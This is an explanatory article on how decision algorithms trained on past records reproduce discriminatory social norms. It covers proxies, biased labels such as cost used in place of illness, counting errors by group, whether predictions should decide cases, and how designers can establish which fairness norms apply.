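# Preventing discrimination in algorithms that reproduce social norms

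## How decision algorithms learn social norms

A decision algorithm is a computer procedure that turns information about a person into a prediction, which an organisation uses to make a decision about them. Employers use these algorithms to sort job applications, banks use them to assess loans, and courts in the United States consult them on bail, sentencing and parole. Developers often use machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision rules from records of earlier cases, instead of writing the rules by hand.

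Those records come from a society with social norms, which *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) defines as the rules by which a group marks out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Some of these norms have been unjust and leave traces in the files on who got a job or a loan. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warn that finding patterns in such files will often replicate the prejudice behind them. They also explain that organisations keep adopting the method because statistical predictions beat expert judgement in many direct comparisons. A 2002 study of mortgage lending found automated assessment more accurate and less racially disparate.

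### From past cases to a decision

A company might use ten years of files on past applicants to build an algorithm that helps sort job applications. Each file holds facts about the applicant, such as degree subject and years of experience, which are called input features. It also holds the outcome the algorithm is to predict, called the label, which is 1 if a manager hired the applicant and 0 if not.

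The training procedure then searches for a formula that turns the features into a number close to the label. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives least squares as a simple example. Write x for an applicant's features, y for the label and r(x) for the number that the formula produces. The procedure adds up (r(x) − y)² over all past applicants and picks the formula with the smallest total. Given unlimited data, the best possible formula is

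r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is simply the share of past applicants with features x whose label was 1. This number is the score. To get from a score to a decision, the company sets a threshold and selects everyone above it. If a wrong selection costs as much as a wrong rejection, the best threshold is 1/2; a company that minds bad hires more than missed talent will set it higher.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied with a mathematics degree and five years' experience, and that the managers, who preferred men, hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. If sex is among the features, the score that best fits the files is 0.6 for these men and 0.3 for these women. The algorithm reproduces the preference for men because it is part of the pattern in the files, even though nobody instructed it to prefer them. With a threshold of 0.4, every man with this profile goes through and no woman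 does. The threshold therefore excludes women more severely than the managers did, since they hired 30% of the women with this profile.

Deleting sex from the files may not prevent the discrimination, because other information can take its place. If nothing else distinguishes the 200 applicants, they all score 0.45, since managers hired 90 of them. But suppose the applications also list memberships, and 50 of the women mention a women's professional association. Managers hired 15 of those 50, so anyone who mentions the association scores 0.3, while the other 150 applicants score 0.5. The women who mentioned it are below the threshold again. Sex is a protected trait, meaning that law or morality restricts treating people differently because of it. The membership has become a proxy for sex, which means it is permitted information that has the same effect in the algorithm as the protected trait.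 Real files contain many weaker clues to a person's sex. *Classification* shows that features that each differ only slightly between two groups can together identify a person's group with high accuracy.

*Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (Reuters, 2018), citing unnamed people who knew the project, reported that Amazon had trained its hiring models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical posts in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral, but had abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not be sure that the tool would not discriminate in some other way.

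### What people do and what they think right

Norms can be descriptive, meaning what people in a society commonly do, or prescriptive (psychologists also say "injunctive"), meaning what people believe one ought to do. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, as Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) point out in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. In one of their experiments on littering, 139 visitors to a hospital returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor or strewn it with rubbish. On the clean floor 11% of people dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on the littered floor. When visitors had just watched a stranger drop one, the figures were 6% and 54%. The experiment changed the evidence of how other people behave, while disapproval of littering in that society remained strong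 and widespread.

An algorithm trained on records from the littered garage would correctly predict that about two in five visitors drop their handbills, but its prediction would not show whether they should. The hiring score is also a frequency of past conduct, which is why training on records of conduct captures the descriptive norm. If the company's policy was always to treat men and women equally, the files record how managers broke that policy, and the algorithm will reproduce their violations instead of the policy.

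Some patterns in the files are not norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* counts a regularity as normative only if a community maintains it by social means. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape are not following a norm. Similarly, a company may have few women engineers on file because the local college taught few, without any pressure from managers. Training does not separate such patterns from norms. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that learning algorithms also have no general way to tell knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as "girls like pink", because the difference rests on social norms and moral judgements.

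Algorithms trained on people's opinions instead of their conduct come closer to learning prescriptive norms, but still fall short. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a system built on a large collection of people's moral judgements, and classes its approach as descriptive. Delphi reflects the fact that people think abandoning babies is bad, which is a different claim from "abandoning babies is bad". Conduct also influences opinion, since people are more willing to say that one should avoid an action if they believe that most others avoid it.

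What a model learns also depends on the question its labellers were asked. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, had some people label facts about an item and others judge whether the item broke a rule. According to MIT's news report on the study, the factual labels implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly, by 8 percent for images in a dress-code task and by 20 percent for images of dogs. Models trained on the two sets of labels gave significantly different judgements. An organisation that reuses factual labels to enforce a rule may therefore get a system that is harsher than human judges would be.

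Ordinary testing will not reveal any of this, because developers usually test an algorithm on the same kind of records they trained it on. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that models trained on tainted examples look like good models under standard evaluation. An early example comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how a staff member wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, partly in the hope of making selection more consistent. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The program was a success by the school's own test, but the panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and the program did the same. It inferred race from surname and place of birth because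 the application form did not ask for it. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

A person analysed the panel's choices and wrote the rules for the St George's program, which did not use machine learning. Today's systems often find such correlations automatically, as *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out, so there may be nobody writing the rules who could have noticed them.

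The computer may not have made matters worse. According to the editorial, 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster medical school. This suggests that selection elsewhere may have been no fairer, although nobody knew the make-up of the applicants. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that the school was caught only because it had put its bias into code that investigators could examine. More generally, Zuiderveen Borgesius writes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) that it matters whether one compares an algorithm with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with those of an ideal world.

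### Where bias comes from

Past human decisions are only one source of bias. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) examined 17 systems from banking, medicine, law and other fields and identified three categories of bias. They call a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly. This excludes a random glitch that spoils one person's credit record and a credit adviser that turns down people who consistently fail to pay.

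Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, and often enters the system despite everyone's intentions. The managers' preference for men is one example. Another is a loan program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because its designers stereotype the people who live there.

Technical bias comes from the design itself. Friedman and Nissenbaum's example is the airline reservation systems of the 1980s, which showed travel agents two to five flights per screen. Agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so an airline that the ranking rule placed lower lost business for reasons that didn't matter to travellers. The same problem arises when a recruiter reads only the first page of a ranked list of candidates.

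Emergent bias appears only in use, usually some time after the design is complete, when the users, the population or society's values have changed. A rule that favours journeys on a single airline is harmless when all the airlines in the system fly national routes, but becomes unfair once international airlines join. When an algorithm has learned social norms, the danger is that it keeps applying them after society has changed. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), a study of lending, argues that machine learning may even slow the change in gender norms by making the status quo seem objective. This is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

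There is better evidence that a system can strengthen its own bias through feedback. Dobbe and colleagues, in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), describe this happening when people's responses to a system go back into its training data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a 2016 analysis by Lum and Isaac, who applied a commercial crime-prediction algorithm to police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. In simulation, the new records concentrated policing further in the same areas. Even so, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, relay the criticism that research on fair machine learning concentrates on pre-existing bias and neglects technical and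 emergent bias, which cleaning the old records will not fix.

The law classifies discrimination by how people are treated or affected, regardless of where the bias came from. Direct discrimination, roughly "disparate treatment" in US law, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination, roughly "disparate impact", means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

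### Counting the errors

Judging an algorithm requires counting its mistakes separately for each group. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. The records list 500 applicants in A and 250 in B as qualified. In each group, the algorithm selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
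| **Recorded as qualified** | 500 | 250 |
| Selected (correct) | 400 | 200 |
| Rejected (wrong) | 100 | 50 |
| **Recorded as unqualified** | 500 | 750 |
| Selected (wrong) | 100 | 150 |
| Rejected (correct) | 400 | 600 |
| **All selected** | 500 | 350 |
| Base rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 150/750 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/250 = 20% |

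The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, which here is being qualified. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly predicted to have it. In group B, that is the 150 wrong selections divided by the 750 unqualified applicants. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are wrongly predicted to lack it.

Even good reference works mix up the denominators of these rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait. In this example, that would mean dividing by the number of people selected, which gives 100/500, or 20%, in group A and 150/350, or 43%, in group B. These figures are useful, but they measure the share of selected people who are unqualified. A reader who mistook them for false positive rates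 would see a large gap between the groups, although the actual false positive rates are equal.

Overall accuracy cannot replace the two error rates. The algorithm classifies 800 people in each group correctly, or 80%. An algorithm that rejected everyone in group B would still classify 750 of them correctly, while rejecting every qualified applicant in the group.

With identical error rates, A still receives 500 places and B 350, because the base rates differ. Whether that is fair depends on which fairness measure one adopts and on whether the records of who is qualified are accurate. Suppose past managers had wrongly recorded 100 capable people in group B as unqualified, and the algorithm selects 20 of them, the same 20% as for the rest of that row. Group B then has 350 capable applicants, of whom the algorithm rejects 130. Its real false negative rate is 37%, although the table would still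 show 20%.

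## Deciding what to predict, and whether a prediction should decide

An algorithm can only learn to predict something that somebody has recorded. What an organisation wants to know, called the target, is often not recorded, so developers choose a label that seems close enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a law school looking for legal ability uses admissions test scores instead. The mismatch between label and target can introduce error before anyone has trained a model. Some error of this kind is inevitable, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), but it is especially troubling when it works against a vulnerable group.

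### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom examine how they work, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the inputs, scores, label and patients' later health for one widely used product. Optum sold it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

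The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending over the coming year.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on who sees a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients.

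The algorithm nevertheless predicted spending, its label, well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers looked to other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. When spending differs this way, an accurate prediction of it has to underrate Black patients' needs, and a developer who checked the scores against spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

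To see how much depended on the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores in each:

| Label | Share of all costs in this top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
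| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the patients selected by the illness model accounted for less of the spending. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money therefore has a reason to predict cost, and the researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice. It was also the usual choice in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

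The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure shows how large the disparity was, not the effect of a new label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same features and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

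Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked, the share would have been 26.9%. Having doctors review the scores was therefore a poor substitute for using a better label.

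Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) review seven prominent healthcare algorithms in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and list bias in the label among the main concerns about them. They also warn that popular methods for making such algorithms fairer can worsen outcomes for patients in every racial and ethnic group.

### When the better label is also a record

Counting illnesses instead of dollars still relies on a doctor having noticed the illness. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how often medical records miss illness among 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from everyone who enrolled, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Among people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and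 62% for anaemia.

The researchers then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. When they tested the 10% with the highest scores, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with abnormal values than models trained on the blood results. For anaemia, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst of those compared at detecting low haemoglobin, so a developer who evaluated the models against the medical record would have picked the wrong one.

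The errors sometimes favoured the disadvantaged group. Among people with unrecorded anaemia, doctors recognised the condition within five years 14 percentage points more often in non-white participants than in white ones, and 11 points more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. Jeong and colleagues could not tell why. A designer therefore has to measure the direction of the error rather than infer it from which group is worse off.

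The blood test is also an imperfect label. For diabetes, training on it raised the share of non-white cases found from 32% to 89%, but the model did so by selecting for testing 74% of the non-white participants who had no diagnosis. Only about 3% of those selected had a value in the diabetes range. Part of the group difference may come from the test, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

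### Arrest as a measure of crime

Courts that assess how dangerous a defendant is face a harder version of this problem, because undetected crime can't be measured directly. Developers usually train risk tools on later arrests, which depend on what people do and on where police look, as the Oakland drug records showed. Some scholars, including Mayson, object to any use of arrest records in these tools. One partial remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only arrests for violent crime, which are thought to depend less on policing.

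Adding information to a model that predicts arrests can lead to worse decisions. Suppose police detect one offence in five in district A and one in ten in district B, and that a resident of each has two arrests. A's resident has probably committed about 10 offences and B's about 20. People with unusually high or low figures tend to move towards the average, so suppose they commit 12 and 18 next year. Police will then arrest A's resident 2.4 times on average (12/5) and B's 1.8 times (18/10). A model that includes the district will correctly predict more arrests for A's resident, and a judge who reads the score as a measure of danger will detain the wrong person. A model without the district would at least score them equally, because they have the same number of past arrests.

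Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove when this happens. Write T for the target, Y for the label, X for the features already in the model and Z for one more feature. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z is on average correlated with Y in one direction, but is correlated with T in the other direction or not at all. Then, provided that the score is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller average error on the target:

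E[(r(X) − T)²] < E[(r(X, Z) − T)²],

where both scores r are the best predictions of Y. In the example, living in A goes with more arrests but fewer offences among people with two arrests, so the designer should drop the district.

But the condition depends on T, which is usually missing. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analysed 25,918 real felony arrests, they had to simulate future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest history, and hurt if they offended sufficiently more. It is impossible to tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

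One test used a synthetic version of the Obermeyer health data to compare two models that predicted cost, one of which left out past spending and demographic details. The model without those details found more high-need patients at every programme size, and more of the patients it chose were Black. A designer who must use a poor label may therefore still reduce the harm by choosing features carefully. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives a similar warning about diabetes screening, where a model trained on diagnoses is likely to steer screening away from uninsured people if it includes insurance status.

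### Checking the label before building the model

A designer can write down the target in words before looking at which columns the database has. In the care programme, the target was arguably who would benefit most from extra help, rather than illness. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a case where a similar assumption fails. Two students are likely to leave college, one because of poor grades and the other to found a company, and academic counselling would help the first far more.

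The next task is to list everyone whose decisions produced the label, and the norms they were following. Medical spending depends on whether a patient sought care, a doctor ordered it and an insurer paid for it. If an employer uses references to measure reliability, the label comes from former managers, who may call a woman unreliable for absences they would overlook in a man. The list should also include whoever decided which people would have a label. A bank, for example, learns whether someone repays a loan only if it approved the loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

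It also matters whether the error differs by group. Suppose 30% of people in both group A and group B are ill, but records include 80% of the cases in A and 50% of those in B. The recorded base rates are 24% and 15%, and a model trained on these records will rate group B as healthier. If records included 60% of the cases in both groups, and the missing cases were random, both recorded base rates would be 18% and the ranking of patients would not change.

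Finding these percentages requires a second, better measure of the target, at least for a sample of people. A designer can then repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison by checking whether, among people with the same score, the average value of the target is the same in each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a tool for comparing candidate labels on small samples and tests it on 1,024 patients from the cost-versus-illness case. When no better measure is available, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the target under many plausible assumptions. If the choice of model depends on the assumption, as it did for crime, the designer has a strong reason not to let the score determine any severe decision.

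### Whether to decide by prediction at all

Choosing a good label does not settle whether a prediction should decide the case. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues that researchers and campaigners have spent a decade comparing groups and have neglected what an institution owes each person. His example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the rates had been equal. Some people would still object to jailing anyone for what they might do, or to a score that defendants can barely understand or challenge.

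His second example is hiring. Vendors advertise that their screening tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview product, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video sharply raised the candidate's score. A useless tool can pass a comparison of groups. In the hiring example of the previous section, a lottery that picked 40% of each group would on average select 40% of the unqualified applicants and reject 60% of the qualified ones in both groups. Its error rates would be equal across groups, even though its selections would be unrelated to applicants' qualifications.

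The argument is right about audits but understates what comparing groups can achieve. Researchers comparing Black and white patients discovered that the health algorithm failed to assess patients' needs, although every patient was owed that assessment. A white patient who rarely got to see a doctor would presumably have scored too low as well.

Defenders of prediction reply that the humans who would otherwise decide are often less accurate and more biased. Narayanan himself cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose simulation of bail decisions found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Albright found that judges more often imposed cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. In medicine, a systematic review reported by TechTarget found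 that many clinical algorithms, including some that use race, reduce disparities.

These results are a good reason not to assume that removing an algorithm makes decisions fairer. But people and algorithms also interact in ways that a simulation leaves out. In one study that Narayanan describes, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants gained more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in largely white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions the most.

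The reply is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A hospital with 100 places and 1,000 candidates has to rank them, so a more accurate ranking is an improvement. A court, however, does not have to detain anyone on the basis of a forecast. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Their answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. An algorithm could predict more accurately than every judge and still not meet that standard. Even when places are scarce, an organisation would under some conditions do more good by spending the model's budget on additional places.

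### What each person can require

At a minimum, people can demand a tool that is accurate enough for what is at stake, though not one that never misjudges them, since no algorithm is right about everyone. The organisation should set the required accuracy in advance and have an outsider test the tool against the target, because the health algorithm would have passed a test against the label.

People also object to being judged only by generalisations about their group. Taken literally, this objection would rule out every prediction, including a manager's hunch, because every prediction is based on other cases. Some philosophers instead ask for more detailed information about the individual. Eidelson would allow statistics about groups as long as the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set them apart. Schauer points out that equality sometimes requires ignoring differences,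 as when an airport scans everyone's bags. A workable rule is that no decision should rest solely on features a person shares with a neighbourhood or demographic group, and that the person can submit their own evidence. Adding more features is not enough, and it can make the score worse if the label is biased.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main arguments for a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh bases it on "informed self-advocacy": people need to know how an institution will decide so that they can plan, and how it did decide so that they can correct mistakes. Jorgensen also argues that people need to know which factors count to make informed choices, especially in criminal law, which must be public to be legitimate. Both arguments support publishing the factors beforehand. Vredenburgh's also supports giving reasons afterwards, which could mean the factors that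 weighed most in a person's case, what they could change to get a different result, or both. Critics reply that human minds are opaque too, and scholars disagree about whether to demand more of machines. That objection is weak where errors need correcting, because a rejected applicant with a mistake in their file needs to find it whether a person or a machine made the decision.

An explanation is of little use without a way to appeal. Narayanan points to the Netherlands, where authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Organisations resist appeals because handling them takes staff, which reduces the savings from automation. He has seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a human to make the final decision. A designer should therefore include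 the cost of appeals when comparing models. A slightly more accurate model is a worse choice if nobody can explain its decisions well enough to review them. The doctors in the health study changed little, so a reviewer also needs evidence beyond the score and the authority to overturn a decision.

The last requirement concerns what happens when many institutions use similar systems. Suppose a few coincidental defaults lead a lending model to treat people called Jamila as bad risks. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary mistake like this becomes a moral concern when it shuts someone out of an important opportunity everywhere, though it is not morally wrong in itself. If ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers, the chance that all ten reject the same good borrower is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same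 model. Each lender's error rate is 10% either way, so no lender would notice the difference in its own tests. Buying from different vendors may not help if the vendors all trained their models on the same data.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem using the philosopher Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that controls access to later opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Fishkin argues that severe bottlenecks often violate equal opportunity even when the criterion for passing them is legitimate. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's thought experiment about a society that gives everything worth having to warriors and selects them by a single test. Even if the test were perfectly fair, people with no talent for fighting would get nothing worth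 having.

Jain and colleagues therefore want several routes to each opportunity, with some using different features and values. This may reduce accuracy, since a lender that avoids the best available model will misjudge more applicants. An easier step is to ask the vendor how many competitors use the same model or training data, and to keep a second route, such as an interview or a manual review, for people the model rejects.

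## Establishing which norms apply and who may decide them

A company that has found a good label still has to decide what counts as treating its applicants fairly. Someone must settle which of society's norms apply before anyone can build or test a system that follows them, even though following society's norms may seem more modest than imposing the designers' own views.

### Why "follow society's norms" is not yet a requirement

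People in the same society often hold conflicting norms. In the hiring experiments reported in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), participants acted as employers choosing candidates. The researchers examined a sample of their written explanations and found that about 12% were trying to enforce gender parity, while 35% wanted to treat similar candidates alike without considering gender. Some discriminated against a group when filling one job and made up for it when filling another.

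Norms also vary by place and by task. In *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), the IEEE, an international association of engineers, regards a universal set of norms for all systems as unrealistic and points out that norms vary even within a single company or nursing home. People may also expect different things of machines than of each other. For example, they may expect a robot to work without regular breaks.

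A community's stated norms can also differ from its behavior. If managers break a company's policy of equal treatment, a designer who reads the policy and one who studies the managers' conduct will infer opposite norms.

A norm can itself be discriminatory. If most people in a town believe that mothers of young children should stay at home, an algorithm that gives them lower scores follows the local prescriptive norm.

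### What people approve of and what is right

In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) distinguishes what people consider important from what is morally valuable. Some people find it important to treat those of another gender, race or age differently, but that does not make discrimination valuable. On this view, a value is something people have reason to care about, whether or not they do.

Moral relativists deny that there is any moral standard beyond the norms of some society. They can point to persistent disagreement between societies, and to the harm that powerful countries have done by imposing their own morality on others. But if a society's norms define what is right, anyone who campaigned against a discriminatory norm was mistaken until most people agreed with them. Relativism may also not settle which norms apply, since an applicant can belong to a country, a religion and a profession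 with different norms.

Defenders of human rights hold that some claims are valid whatever other people think. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, start from the four values behind the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They treat these as moral values rather than case law, so the resulting requirements can go beyond the law. They accept that human rights are controversial and that other cultures may choose differently, but defend the Charter as the most widely shared set of values among EU member states, which is itself an appeal to agreement. A more practical weakness is that rights are abstract, so participants who enforced gender parity and participants who ignored gender could both claim to respect equality.

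The IEEE takes a position between the two. It says that designers should identify local norms, but that human rights must limit which norms a system follows, and that a community may have to be persuaded to accept humanitarian principles over racist or sexist practices. The dispute often makes little difference, because a relativist can condemn sexist hiring by the standards of a country that forbids it. It matters most where the law and the majority both support the discrimination, because a designer can still appeal to human rights in refusing to reproduce it, but would struggle to justify refusing on relativist grounds.

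### Law and professional judgement

Designers can look for norms in the law, professional or philosophical judgement, surveys, and deliberation with the people affected. The law is the easiest to find because it is public and written down. In a democracy, it also has an authority that surveys lack, because elected representatives made it and voters can replace them.

Some laws have required discrimination, such as the statutes that reserved skilled jobs for white workers in apartheid South Africa. The IEEE therefore recommends building laws into a system only if those laws do not violate humanitarian or community moral principles. Law also leaves much undecided. For example, a general ban on discrimination does not specify how large a gap in error rates a programmer should tolerate.

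Engineers and ethicists can work out what a proposed rule would do, and can criticise a norm that nearly everyone else accepts. But they do not all notice the same problems. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology and recommends drawing on several. A utilitarian would add up a hiring tool's benefits and harms for everyone, while a Kantian would ask whether it treats applicants merely as a means. Using both theories makes an oversight less likely but does not settle what to do when they conflict.

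Experts also lack a mandate to decide which norms apply, and the fairness measures they use can differ from those other people prefer. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a decision stay the same if the person's protected trait had been different. They chose measures they had designed themselves 28 times and equal opportunity, which requires selecting the same share of qualified people from each group, 20 times. AI experts, by contrast, often use measures that are easier to implement, such as demographic parity, which requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate.

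### Asking the public

Surveys can reach thousands of people who would never attend a workshop. In spring 2018, Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked US residents how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants (*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, 2019). The officer could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates (about $31,800 and $18,200 for rates of 70% and 40%).

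The 200 participants in the first study rated proportional division fairer than an equal split for every pair of rates tested. In a second study, 1,800 other people also learned the applicants' race, and proportional division again received the most support. When the applicants' rates were 70% and 40%, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only if the better applicant was white, which the researchers interpret as some support for affirmative action. Employers can't easily apply proportional division because a job can't be divided. They could only approximate it with a weighted lottery.

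Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested how far people agree on how algorithms should treat different groups. Of their 1,193 US participants, 598 read about an algorithm recommending applicants for interview and 595 about one recommending defendants for bail. Participants were told that the algorithm treated everyone equally, favoured historically marginalised groups or favoured historically privileged ones, or were told nothing about how it treated groups. They rated equal treatment above both kinds of favouritism in fairness, trust, objectivity and support, and participants of all political leanings liked it.

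They disagreed about favouring marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated this as positively as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as negatively as favouring the privileged. In the bail study, the clear division was between white and non-white participants. Part of the explanation is that people disagreed about who is marginalised. Telling them about past and present discrimination made no significant difference. A survey's average on this question will therefore depend on who takes part, and a designer who reports only the average will hide the disagreement. (Whether an algorithm should correct unequal patterns at all is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

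The fairness metric people prefer also varies by country. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about hiring and two kinds of award. Participants chose among equal numbers from each group, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also that the same share of unqualified people be selected from each group. Equal opportunity was the most common choice in Japan and the United States, equalized odds in China, and equal numbers in France.

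However, the researchers kept only participants who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000, and only 241 in France. If every question had four options, as the first two did, about 11% of people guessing at random would still pass, so some of the remaining answers may come from people who did not understand the questions. French participants favoured equal numbers, which is also the easiest measure to understand. Sasaki and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the preference, along with the measure's resemblance to French affirmative action.

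Results differ even within one country. In a survey of 100 people, Srivastava (2019, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*) found that demographic parity best matched lay people's idea of fairness in two scenarios, which Sasaki and colleagues identify as predicting crime and skin cancer.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science networks, about a cancer test for two racial groups. When participants had no information about differences between the groups, they preferred equal accuracy. When they learned that models trained separately on each group reached different accuracies, for example 88% and 78%, they often judged it fairer to keep that difference. One alternative was 88% accuracy for both groups, which would improve diagnoses for one group without worsening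 them for the other. A hospital that could achieve this would have no good reason to keep the gap, even if participants rated keeping it as fairer.

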